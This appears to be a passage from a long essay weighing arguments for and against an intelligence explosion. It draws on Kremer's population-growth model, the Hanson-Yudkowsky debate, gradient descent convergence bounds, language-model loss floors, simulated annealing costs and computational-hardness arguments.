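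This is the equation for singular growth. The population's relative growth rate rises in proportion to its size, although no individual in the model becomes more intelligent.

Kremer's data fit this surprisingly well until recently. Each growth rate in the table is the average up to the next date in his series, and the doubling times follow from the rates.

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
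|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Between the first row and 1960, population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. The early figures are rough estimates, though Kremer got similar results from three other data sets. Long-run series for world output add less support than they seem to, because they are not independent of the population series. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong (1998) filled a gap in the output record by inferring income from population growth.

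Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted, and rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 their technology ranked in the order of their land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were all hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

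Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. When Kremer fits the model to the Old World, it predicts only about a sixth of the population density that he reports for the Americas. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that human ability grows at a rate fixed by the brain. Yudkowsky contrasted minds that rewrite themselves with constant brains, which he said made knowledge grow exponentially or a little faster. The comparison weakens that contrast too, because in Kremer's model constant brains are enough for singular growth as long as more technology keeps producing more researchers.

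That condition failed in the twentieth century. As incomes rose, people had fewer children, and population growth peaked in the 1960s instead of accelerating without limit. A machine economy might meet the condition again, since its owners could spend output on more machine researchers without waiting for children to grow up. Advocates of an intelligence explosion can therefore use Kremer's result too, but to argue for an explosion driven by copying machines rather than by machines rewriting themselves.

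World output now grows at roughly 3 per cent a year, and the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, or 2.6 per cent a year, according to the figure Yudkowsky used in 2013. Many machines have improved faster than this on a single measure, as computer chips did for decades. To outgrow civilisation, a machine would have to improve faster across everything people work out together, including what they work out with the help of chips. Civilisation's growth rate has also risen before and can rise again.

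### The gradualist position

Hanson starts from this larger comparison in the 2008 debate. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his posts about an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and plans to improve them in secret until it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He says that sets of tools do sometimes improve one another in a rapid burst, but that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

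Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in detail years before others did. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. Innovators trade or copy each other's improvements, which is easier when they share standards. A group that keeps its discoveries secret loses access to the discoveries of other groups.

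Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the team's work fed back too slowly into its ability to do more. That is a fair reply about Engelbart's case, since a better mouse saves a programmer some time but does not make the programmer better at inventing. Hanson's wider point still holds, because it concerns where improvements come from, and most came from outside Engelbart's laboratory.

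Hanson's view is compatible with fast growth. In his model, an economy of brain emulations doubles in months. He doubts that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, so the dispute is largely about who would share in the growth. If AI systems spread through the economy, their gains become part of civilisation's growth, and asking whether machines outgrow civilisation means comparing a part with the whole. Machines and the rest of civilisation become separate competitors only if the gains stay inside one project.

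Christiano reaches a similar position by looking at how research works. People already improve their research tools and then use them to make further improvements. He expects AI to join this loop task by task, with people still contributing wherever the machines are weak. Research would then speed up continuously, though over years rather than decades, and other companies could adopt the improvements much as they do now. On this view, Yudkowsky's k is already above 1 well before any takeoff, so progress would not jump suddenly when an AI starts to improve itself.

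In 2022 Christiano expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with about a trillion as his middle estimate. If a small team's AI transformed AI research while earning little elsewhere, that would be strong evidence against his view.

His opponents replied that many abilities might arrive together. Humans never evolved separate faculties for astrophysics and biochemistry, yet these and many other sciences advanced rapidly within a few centuries, so a machine that could do one might soon be able to do them all. But brains of modern size had existed for hundreds of thousands of years before then. If those brains already had the faculty for science, the delay is evidence that science also needed much else.

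### Culture and the brain it runs on

The AI researcher François Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, centres on this point. He argued that a brain is intelligent only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and that a child who grows up without human company does not become a capable adult. Much of what people can do depends on things outside their heads, such as language, books and computers, so improving the brain alone would soon run into limits set by everything around it. In Chollet's view, it is civilisation that improves itself, and a very capable AI would be another contributor.

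Much of the evidence above fits his account. Test scores rose by two standard deviations within about four generations, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Tasmanians presumably had the same kind of brain as the people of the Old World, but with only a few thousand minds to share and preserve knowledge, they lost some of what their ancestors knew.

However, all these comparisons hold the brain roughly constant and vary what surrounds it. They show that culture matters, but not how much a different brain would matter in the same culture. Psychologists have tried that comparison by raising chimpanzees in their own homes, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk. Human culture depends on a brain that no one has been able to redesign, and that brain may limit what people can achieve as much as their culture does. But the designers of a machine can train it on what civilisation has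 already written down and then redesign the machine itself.

This reply is strong against the claim that environment alone sets the limit, but weaker as an argument about speed. The closest thing we have to a record of minds and culture improving together is the accelerating growth that Püschel and colleagues found in hominin brains, where every change had to spread through a population by births and deaths. Developers can install a change in a machine overnight, which shortens each round of improvement, but how much ability a round adds depends on the method used to find the change.

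## Why gradient descent is fast but bounded

Developers use gradient descent to find most of the changes that improve a neural network. This optimisation method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces an objective most steeply. It dates from the 1840s and is one of the main examples behind the counterargument that a fast search can still have a limit.

An optimisation method determines how fast a solution improves, up to a limit set by the objective. Progress doesn't always slow down, since some methods speed up as they approach the answer. People in online debates often make the cruder argument that every optimiser's progress slows down. Some conclude this from working with genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by mutation and selection, and whose improvements get smaller and rarer as a run goes on.

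### The update rule

An objective function f turns each candidate solution x into a number, which the method tries to make as small as possible. The candidate may be a single number or a list of billions, such as the parameters of a neural network, the adjustable values that determine its behaviour. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of f at x, one for each entry, and it points in the direction of steepest rise. Gradient descent moves the opposite way:

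x_{k+1} = x_k − α∇f(x_k),

where k counts the steps and α is the step size.

The step size α determines whether gradient descent reaches the minimum. For example, f(x) = x² has slope 2x and its minimum at 0. Starting from x = 1 with α = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8, so x approaches 0 steadily. With α = 0.5, x reaches 0 in one step. With α = 1, it alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and with α = 1.1, each step takes it further from 0. The safe step size depends on how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the slope never changes by more than L times the distance moved (for x², L is 2). Wright (2025) shows in his survey *Optimization in Theory and Practice* that a step with α = 1/L then lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the overall steepness. The guaranteed decrease therefore shrinks as the slope flattens.

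Gradient descent has a limit only if its objective has one, as nearly all objectives used in practice do. On f(x) = −x², which has no minimum, a step size of 0.1 multiplies x by 1.2 at every step, so x grows exponentially without end. Anyone who treats gradient descent as a model of self-improvement must therefore argue separately that intelligence has a limit too.

### How fast the error falls

The error after k steps is the difference between f at the current point and f at its minimum. How fast it must fall depends on the shape of f. A convex function is shaped like a bowl: a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It has no separate valleys, so any local minimum is also the best point overall. With steps of size 1/L on such a function, the error after k steps is at most

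L‖x_0 − x*‖² / 2k,

where ‖x_0 − x*‖ is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. Ten times as many steps make the bound ten times smaller.

A strongly convex function also curves upwards by at least some fixed amount μ everywhere, so it has no nearly flat stretches. On these functions, each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/κ, where κ = L/μ, so the error shrinks exponentially. A round bowl has a κ near 1 and takes few steps, but a long, narrow valley has a large κ and can take thousands.

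In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov found a faster method that uses the same information. It keeps some momentum from the previous step and measures the slope slightly ahead of the current point. On convex functions its error falls as 1/k², and on strongly convex ones the number of steps needed grows with √κ instead of κ. The table compares three of these guarantees, with every constant set to 1.

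| Steps (k) | Convex, gradient descent: 1/k | Convex, Nesterov's method: 1/k² | Strongly convex, gradient descent, κ = 100: 0.99^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The last column is the worst of the three for more than 600 steps and the best after about 1,450, so someone who compared them early would rank them wrongly. With each step, the error shrinks by a smaller and smaller proportion in the first two columns and by a constant proportion in the third. In all three, f approaches its minimum and never goes below it.

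Nesterov also proved a limit on the rate. Consider any method that builds its steps from the slopes it has already measured, as all of those above do. For some convex function, its error after k steps is at least

3L‖x_0 − x*‖² / 32(k + 1)².

The proof uses a function of n variables in which each variable interacts only with its neighbours. A method that starts with every variable at zero can make only one more of them nonzero per step, but all n are nonzero in the solution. The bound holds only for the first n/2 steps, but for a network with a billion parameters that is half a billion steps. The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) describes the gap between gradient descent and the lower bound, which Nesterov's method closed.

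No person or machine can beat this bound, however ingenious. *LongTails* (2026), an automated research project, produced a method for smooth convex problems that matches Nesterov's rate but doesn't beat it. Methods slower than the bound can still be improved. Wright describes recent schedules for plain gradient descent that occasionally take a much longer step than 1/L. Such a step can temporarily increase f, but over many steps the error falls roughly as 1/k^1.27 instead of 1/k. These schedules speed up a method from the 1840s, but it still heads for the same minimum.

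### An accelerating method with a fixed destination

Newton's method also takes account of how the slope changes, which lets it choose much better steps near a solution. To find the square root of 2, it repeatedly averages the current guess with 2 divided by that guess:

x_{k+1} = (x_k + 2/x_k) / 2.

The same rule minimises x³/3 − 2x for positive x, because the function's slope, x² − 2, is zero at √2. Starting from 1, the method gives these values.

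| Step | Value | Error | Reduction in error from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.086 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 1.416667 | 0.0025 | 35-fold |
| 3 | 1.414216 | 0.0000021 | about 1,200-fold |
| 4 | 1.414213562375 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | about 1.3 million-fold |

Each error equals the previous error squared, divided by twice the previous value, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step. If a researcher defined the optimiser's ability as 1 divided by the error, it would grow faster than exponentially and without limit. But the value itself moves by 0.083, then 0.0025, then 0.000002, and settles on a fixed number.

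Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on how the answer will be used. A carpenter who needs √2 to four decimal places gains nothing after the third step, but someone doing a long calculation in which small errors multiply might want all the digits. The example shows that optimisers don't always slow down, and that acceleration doesn't imply limitless improvement.

### Two valleys

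Few of the objectives that developers use to train neural networks are convex, and for other smooth functions the guarantee is much weaker. If f never falls below some value f_min, then at least one of the first T points that gradient descent visits has a slope no steeper than

√(2L(f(x_0) − f_min) / T).

Guaranteeing a slope ten times gentler takes a hundred times as many steps. Even then, the method has found only a nearly flat place. This might be the global minimum, a local minimum (lower than the points around it but possibly higher than a distant one), or a saddle point, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others.

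A function of one variable is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.1x.

The graph of f has two valleys, separated by a low hump near x = 0.10. Gradient descent from x = 1.5 with a step size of 0.1 reaches 1.30 after one step, 1.06 after five and 0.99 after ten. The first step cuts f from 0.291 to 0.002. As the method approaches the bottom of the valley near x = 0.946, where f is about −0.153, the remaining distance shrinks by about 17 per cent per step. The other valley is deeper, with f about −0.352 at its lowest point near x = −1.047. The method can't reach it from this starting point because it would have to climb the hump, and with small steps it never goes uphill.

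How good the final answer is depends on where the method starts. From x = 0.2 it ends in the poorer valley, but from x = 0 it ends in the better one, even though the slope at x = 0 is much gentler than at x = 1.5. A recklessly large step can also help by luck. With a step size of 0.75, the method jumps from x = 1.5 to x = 0.02, on the far side of the hump, and then descends into the better valley. Simulated annealing is designed to move uphill sometimes, by accepting a worse point.

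Even reaching a flat place can be hard. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to find a point where gradient descent stops, using any method. On a bounded region such a point always exists, and a proposed one is quick to check. They proved that finding one is as hard as any problem in both of two well-studied classes, even if x has only two entries and lies within a square.

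A problem in the first class, PPAD, is like searching a network of one-way streets in which no junction has more than one way in and one way out. The traveller starts at the end of one street and must find another end, which has to exist. A problem in the second class, PLS, is like searching a landscape for a place with no lower neighbour. Following the streets or walking downhill works eventually, but a short description can define a network or landscape with more places than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the walk may pass through a large share of them. Nobody knows a general shortcut for either class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A fast way to find the stopping points of gradient descent would be a shortcut for every problem that belongs to both classes.

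This result has little bearing on ordinary training, because the difficulty arises only at extreme precision. Under the guarantee above, each extra decimal place multiplies the number of steps by a hundred, so fifty extra places multiply it by 10¹⁰⁰. Fearnley and colleagues show that gradient descent finishes in reasonable time at ordinary precision. Convex problems remain easy even at extreme precision. The theorem is more relevant to the claim that a cleverer machine could always find a faster method. If the computer scientists are right, some simply stated problems have no such method.

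### The floor under a language model's loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, using slopes estimated from small samples of text because the whole collection is too large to use at every step.

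This objective has a minimum above zero because people's next words are not fully predictable. Suppose that "heads" and "tails" are equally likely to follow "The coin came up". The best possible model gives each a probability of 50 per cent and has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives "heads" 99 per cent has a higher average loss of 2.31. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, the loss is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the next token given the context, which is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A bigger model or more data can shrink only the second part.

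Researchers estimate the floor from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's final loss to its size and the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found no deviation from a steady power-law decline, but noted that the trends "must eventually level off" because natural language has non-zero entropy. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) added a constant for this irreducible loss and fitted such curves in several domains. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known version to more than 400 training runs:

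L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. The constant 1.69 should be the entropy of natural text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised that estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, repeated the fit, and put the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The two estimates differed partly because the program that searched for the original best-fitting curve had stopped before it reached the minimum.

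The table applies both formulas, with unrounded constants, to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team trained with 70 billion parameters (N) on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Training computation grows with the product of N and D, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times as much computation.

| Model | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 10 times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
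| 100 times the parameters and tokens | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit on either | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The 2022 formula predicts that a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data would have a loss below the refit's floor. The two curves are close together over the range of the data but diverge beyond it. Hoffmann's practical advice, to increase model size and data at about the same rate, has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust to changes in the analysis.

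Fitting a scaling law is an optimisation problem with many local minima. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure had returned. The curves' predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss at larger scales differed by factors of 14 to 146. They then wrote a program that divides the space of possible curves into boxes and discards any box that provably can't contain the best one. The program guarantees a fit close to the best possible. This is feasible with five unknown constants, but the computation required in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, which makes the method impractical for a network with billions of parameters. On one artificial data set, even two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum disagreed by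 a factor of 75, so the disagreement arises partly because the data don't determine the curve well enough.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the floor. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six models from the Pythia family with and without a constant term, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. The fitted constant may include more than the entropy of text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that the irreducible loss may be higher if a network's architecture can't express the solutions to some tasks. In that case, part of the limit that seems to come from the objective would come from the architecture, and a better architecture could lower the floor.

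More recent models are still above the loss floor. For web pages gathered in August 2026, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the floor at 0.317 per byte of text, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. (These figures are per byte, so they aren't comparable with the per-token figures above.) Three openly available models with 9.7 billion parameters each had an average loss of 0.446. On those estimates, between a quarter and two-fifths of their loss was still reducible. The exponents fitted to the public model families imply that halving the distance to the floor takes between 9 and 38 times as many parameters, and in some families more training data as well. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at very large budgets the formula approaches its constant and all training configurations become equally effective,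 whether they favour a bigger model or more data.

### A floor on loss is not a known ceiling on ability

Advocates of an intelligence explosion can accept all this and still deny that it limits intelligence, because the floor is an average over many kinds of token. In text without mistakes, a perfect predictor would have no loss after "37 × 43 =", where the answer must be 1591, but it would have a substantial loss after "My favourite colour is", where the context doesn't determine the answer. A model could therefore correctly answer every question that the context settles and still have an average loss of 1.82. The floor measures how much of human writing the context leaves undetermined, which no amount of intelligence could change.

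Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla's loss on a collection of web text was only about 3.5 per cent lower, but on exam-style questions in 57 subjects it averaged 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0, or about a fifth fewer wrong answers. Lower loss did not improve every score, since Chinchilla got 32 per cent on the college mathematics questions against Gopher's 37. Nobody could have predicted either result from the loss curve alone, let alone what a model could do once its loss reached the floor.

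I think this reply refutes the claim that 1.82 is a ceiling on intelligence, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. In some tasks, such as predicting which of two designs a client will prefer on a whim, the uncertain part is the part that matters. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* concludes that if a task requires a loss below the floor, no combination of scaling and richer context will achieve it, and the sensible response is to redefine the task. The objective also rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. A perfect predictor of student essays would reproduce errors as often as students make them. It might well have worked out the right answers, but the objective doesn't reward it for writing them where students would have made mistakes. Developers can change the objective, for example to reward correct answers, but the new objective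 will also have a limit.

### Do large networks get stuck?

The two-valley example also makes gradient descent look worse than it usually is. In one dimension, a flat place is a local minimum if the ground rises to the left and right. With a billion parameters, the ground has to rise in every direction, so a single downward direction provides a way out. On f(x, y) = x² − y², for instance, the slope is zero at the origin, but gradient descent stops there only if it starts with y at exactly zero. Wright cites a proof that gradient descent with a suitable constant step size and a random starting point almost certainly doesn't end at saddle points like this one. He also reports that efficient methods reach the global minimum for many non-convex problems, mostly in machine learning.

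These proofs don't cover the training of a large language model, but repeated training runs offer some direct evidence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting values, among other things. They excluded any run whose loss was more than 0.01 above the median for its size. All ten runs they used at 70 million parameters passed, with an average loss of 0.755. If poor valleys were a serious obstacle, some of those runs should have ended with a much higher loss than the others. At other sizes the team kept as few as six runs, so bad outcomes do seem to occur.

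But the ten networks had learnt different things. Pooling their predictions reduced the loss to 0.717, because the networks made partly different mistakes. Gradient descent had led them to different solutions of nearly equal quality, and none had captured everything that the group had. This suggests that similar results from different starting points are not evidence that each run has found the best solution. It doesn't prove that a single network of the original size could have done as well as the pooled predictor, which uses ten times as many parameters.

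For large networks, then, poor local minima are probably a smaller obstacle than limited size, limited data and the floor itself. That conclusion applies to parameters, which a training program can change by tiny amounts while it measures the slope. A system that redesigns itself would also have to choose among architectures and pieces of code. Replacing one algorithm with another is a discrete change, so there is no slope to show which replacement will help. A design can easily be better than every design one edit away and still be far from the best.

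## The cost of escaping a local optimum by simulated annealing

Simulated annealing can leave a local optimum by accepting a worse point. It needs no slope, so it also works on discrete designs, such as the arrangement of circuits on a chip. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi applied it to the design of computers at IBM in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1983). The name comes from the way people grow crystals, by melting a substance, cooling it slowly and keeping it near its freezing point for a long time. If they cool it too fast, the atoms lock into a flawed crystal or a glass, the physical equivalent of a local minimum. A search that accepts only improvements corresponds to cooling the substance as fast as possible.

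To make an objective f as small as possible, the method works as follows:

1. Start with any solution and a high temperature T. This is just a number, in the same units as f.
2. Propose a small random change and calculate its effect on f.
3. If f would fall or stay the same, accept the change.
4. If f would rise by d, accept the change with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Repeat many times, lower T a little, and continue until the solution stops changing.

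Physicists had used the acceptance rule since 1953 to simulate atoms at a fixed temperature. If T stays constant for long enough, and each proposal is as likely as its reverse, the search visits each solution with probability proportional to exp(−f/T). At high temperatures all solutions are almost equally likely, and as T approaches zero nearly all the probability goes to the best ones.

### Climbing out of the poorer valley

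On the two-valley function, gradient descent from x = 1.5 ended in the poorer valley, and leaving that valley means climbing about 0.158. At T = 0.1, annealing accepts a single move of that size with probability about 0.21. At T = 0.02, the probability is about 0.0004, or once in 2,700 attempts. Splitting the climb into smaller moves doesn't help, because their probabilities multiply and the chance of accepting them all in a row is still exp(−0.158/T).

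A high temperature makes escape easy but also makes the search less likely to stay in the better valley, whose bottom is lower by about 0.2. At T = 0.1, a search that runs for long enough is about seven times as likely to be at the better bottom as at the poorer one. At T = 0.02 it is about 22,000 times as likely, but it may take a very long time to get there. Slow cooling is a compromise that gives the search time to move to the better valley while it can still cross the hump, and then lets it settle.

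In larger problems, the search settles the broad outline of a solution before the details. *Metropolis method in the canonical ensemble and simulated annealing*, a set of lecture slides that reprints part of the 1983 paper, gives an example from the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. In the example, the cities lay in nine separate clusters. At T = 1.2 the route within each cluster was still a tangle, but long jumps across several clusters had already disappeared. The order in which the route visited the clusters stopped changing at about T = 0.4, and below that only the local details improved.

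### What a guarantee costs

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, worked out how slowly the temperature must fall for annealing to be certain of success in the long run. Call the depth of a local minimum the smallest climb that lets the search get from there to a global minimum. Suppose the temperature at step k is

T = c / log(k + 1).

The probability that the search is at a global minimum then tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global.

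This is because escape depends on the sum of the acceptance probabilities over all steps. Under this schedule, the probability of accepting a climb of d at step k is 1/(k + 1)^(d/c). If c equals d, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so the search always gets another chance to escape. If c is half of d, they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.65, so the search may stay trapped forever.

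Hajek's theorem applies to a finite set of solutions, so suppose x can take only the 4,001 values from −2 to 2 spaced 0.001 apart, and each move goes to a neighbouring value. The smallest safe c is then about 0.158. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach various temperatures, and how long they take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Temperature | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
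| 0.02 | 2,700 | 3 microseconds |
| 0.01 | 7 million | 7 milliseconds |
| 0.005 | 5 × 10¹³ | 15 hours |
| 0.0025 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 89 billion years |

Halving the temperature T squares the number of steps needed to escape a local optimum. It also roughly halves the remaining error, because a search that has settled in a valley is on average about T/2 above the bottom. Halving the error can therefore turn an overnight job into one that takes several times the age of the universe.

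The same computer could check all 4,001 values in four microseconds. This is an extreme case, but Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, criticise the theory in general for the same reason. The constants in its guarantees are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so the theory doesn't show that annealing is better than trying every solution. For very long runs, the guarantee for a random walk, which ignores the objective, is stronger than the one for annealing.

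The depth also depends on which moves the search may make. If x could change by 2 in one move, the search could jump from the poorer valley into the better one without climbing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that inventing effective moves takes insight into the problem. A designer with that insight can therefore remove a barrier that would hold up a search without those moves for years.

### Faster cooling without the guarantee

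People usually cool much faster, for example by multiplying the temperature T by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.999, T falls from 1 to 0.01 after about 4,600 steps and to 0.005 after about 5,300. The chances of crossing any given barrier then have a finite sum over all steps, so Hajek's guarantee no longer applies.

Simulated annealing can still give good results. For travelling salesman problems with up to 6,000 cities, the 1983 paper reports routes at least 15 per cent shorter than the average result of always going to the nearest unvisited city. The largest such problem with a published, proven optimum that the researchers knew of had 318 cities. They found that the effort needed for good results grew in proportion to the number of cities or a small power of it, while the effort needed by every known exact method grew exponentially.

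Kirkpatrick and colleagues also concluded that it was "not very fruitful" to look for the absolute best solution. When engineers divide circuits between two chips, for example, they want few connections between the chips, which favours putting everything on one, but they also want to split the circuits about equally. No arrangement satisfies both aims completely, and many different compromises are almost equally good, so an engineer would gain very little by finding the best one.

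Annealing isn't always the best way to find such compromises. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis summarise a large comparison in which annealing divided networks at most about 5 per cent better than traditional methods in the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, it beat simple methods that accept only improvements, but consistently did worse than a specialised algorithm that Lin and Kernighan published in 1973.

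### A problem that annealing makes hard

A search may be slow because the problem is hard or because the method is wrong for it. In the maximum matching problem, the method is the cause. The task is to pair up as many nodes of a network as possible, so that each pair shares a link and no node is in two pairs. For example, suppose four people sit in a row and each will work only with a neighbour. If the middle two pair up, the outer two have no partner, and the only way to get two pairs is to break up the middle pair first.

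Sasaki and Hajek proved in *The time complexity of maximum matching by simulated annealing* (1988) that neither basic annealing nor any method in a fairly large related class can always find a maximum matching in polynomial average time. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of nodes in the graph. Jack Edmonds had already published an exact polynomial-time algorithm for the same problem in 1965.

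Simulated annealing can be slow to find the largest possible matching even though the barriers are low. From any smaller matching, the search can reach a larger one by breaking up one pair, forming another with one of the freed nodes, and continuing along a chain of such swaps. It never has to fall more than one pair below its starting point, so every local optimum has a depth of at most 1. But in a large network, the search can wander among an enormous number of swaps that lead nowhere, whereas Edmonds's algorithm looks for the right chain systematically.

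Sasaki and Hajek also proved that annealing at a suitable constant temperature finds nearly maximum matchings in polynomial average time on any network. So even a badly suited method can get close to the optimum quickly, and in this case the long running time comes from finding the last few pairs. Annealing supports only limited conclusions about intelligence, because the bound applies to one family of methods and a researcher who understood the problem had already found a method that avoids it.

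### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, in a precise but unusual sense, no search method is better at everything. Their no-free-lunch theorems concern all the functions that assign values from a finite list to a finite set of points. If every function counts equally, any two search methods that never check the same point twice perform equally well on average.

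An example with three points, each with the value 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight ways to assign these values. Whichever point a method checks first, it finds a 1 in four of them, and whichever point it checks next, it finds a 1 in two of the remaining four. Every method therefore finds a 1 within two checks in six of the eight cases, even if it picks points at random. On larger sets, a method that heads towards worse points does as well on average as one that heads towards better ones.

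But almost none of these functions resemble a problem that anyone wants to solve. With 1,000 points there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, and in any given programming language, programs shorter than 900 bits can compute fewer than one in 10³⁰ of them. The rest are close to pure noise, where the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next. Real problems have regularities. For example, two cities close to a third are close to each other, and the two-valley function's formula fits on one line.

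The theorems show that a search method beats chance only if it suits the problems it is used on. They apply to people as much as to machines, and people plainly do better than guesswork on the problems they face, so the theorems don't show that a machine can't become better at solving problems in general. To find a better search method, an AI has to learn something about the world, not just reason about search.

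### The argument from computational hardness

A more serious argument starts with problems that have structure but still seem to need an enormous amount of computation, such as the travelling salesman problem. This problem is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time exact method for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

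In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used this kind of difficulty to argue against a hard takeoff. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows as the square of the size. Naam argued that if the work of designing a mind grows in the same way with its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

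The 70 per cent seems to be the square root of 2, divided by 2. That figure would follow if the original team could design only its own equal, but Naam has just supposed that it designed something twice as intelligent. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen objects more simply that an AI could always produce a successor 100 per cent as intelligent as itself by copying itself.

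Naam's second essay has a more careful version, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can create an AI of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence being created, a designer of intelligence A can reach 2√A in the same time with the same resources. The table shows the intelligence of each successive AI under four assumptions about difficulty. The last column assumes that a thousand times as much computing power makes each designer a thousand times as productive.

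| Difficulty of designing intelligence N | First four AIs | Ceiling | Ceiling with 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none | none |
| Proportional to N² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Proportional to N³ | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 | 89 |
| Proportional to e^N | 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 3.15 | 11.3 |

Naam is right that the sequence levels off in all but the first case. Gwern replies that the ceiling comes from holding resources fixed, and that a capable AI would obtain more. The last column supports this reply if difficulty grows as the square, since the ceiling then rises in step with computing power. If difficulty grows exponentially, the reply is much weaker because a thousandfold increase in computing power raises the ceiling less than fourfold. Nobody has measured which row describes the design of minds, and Naam offers only analogies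 with chemistry and problems such as the travelling salesman.

### Approximate answers and modest advantages

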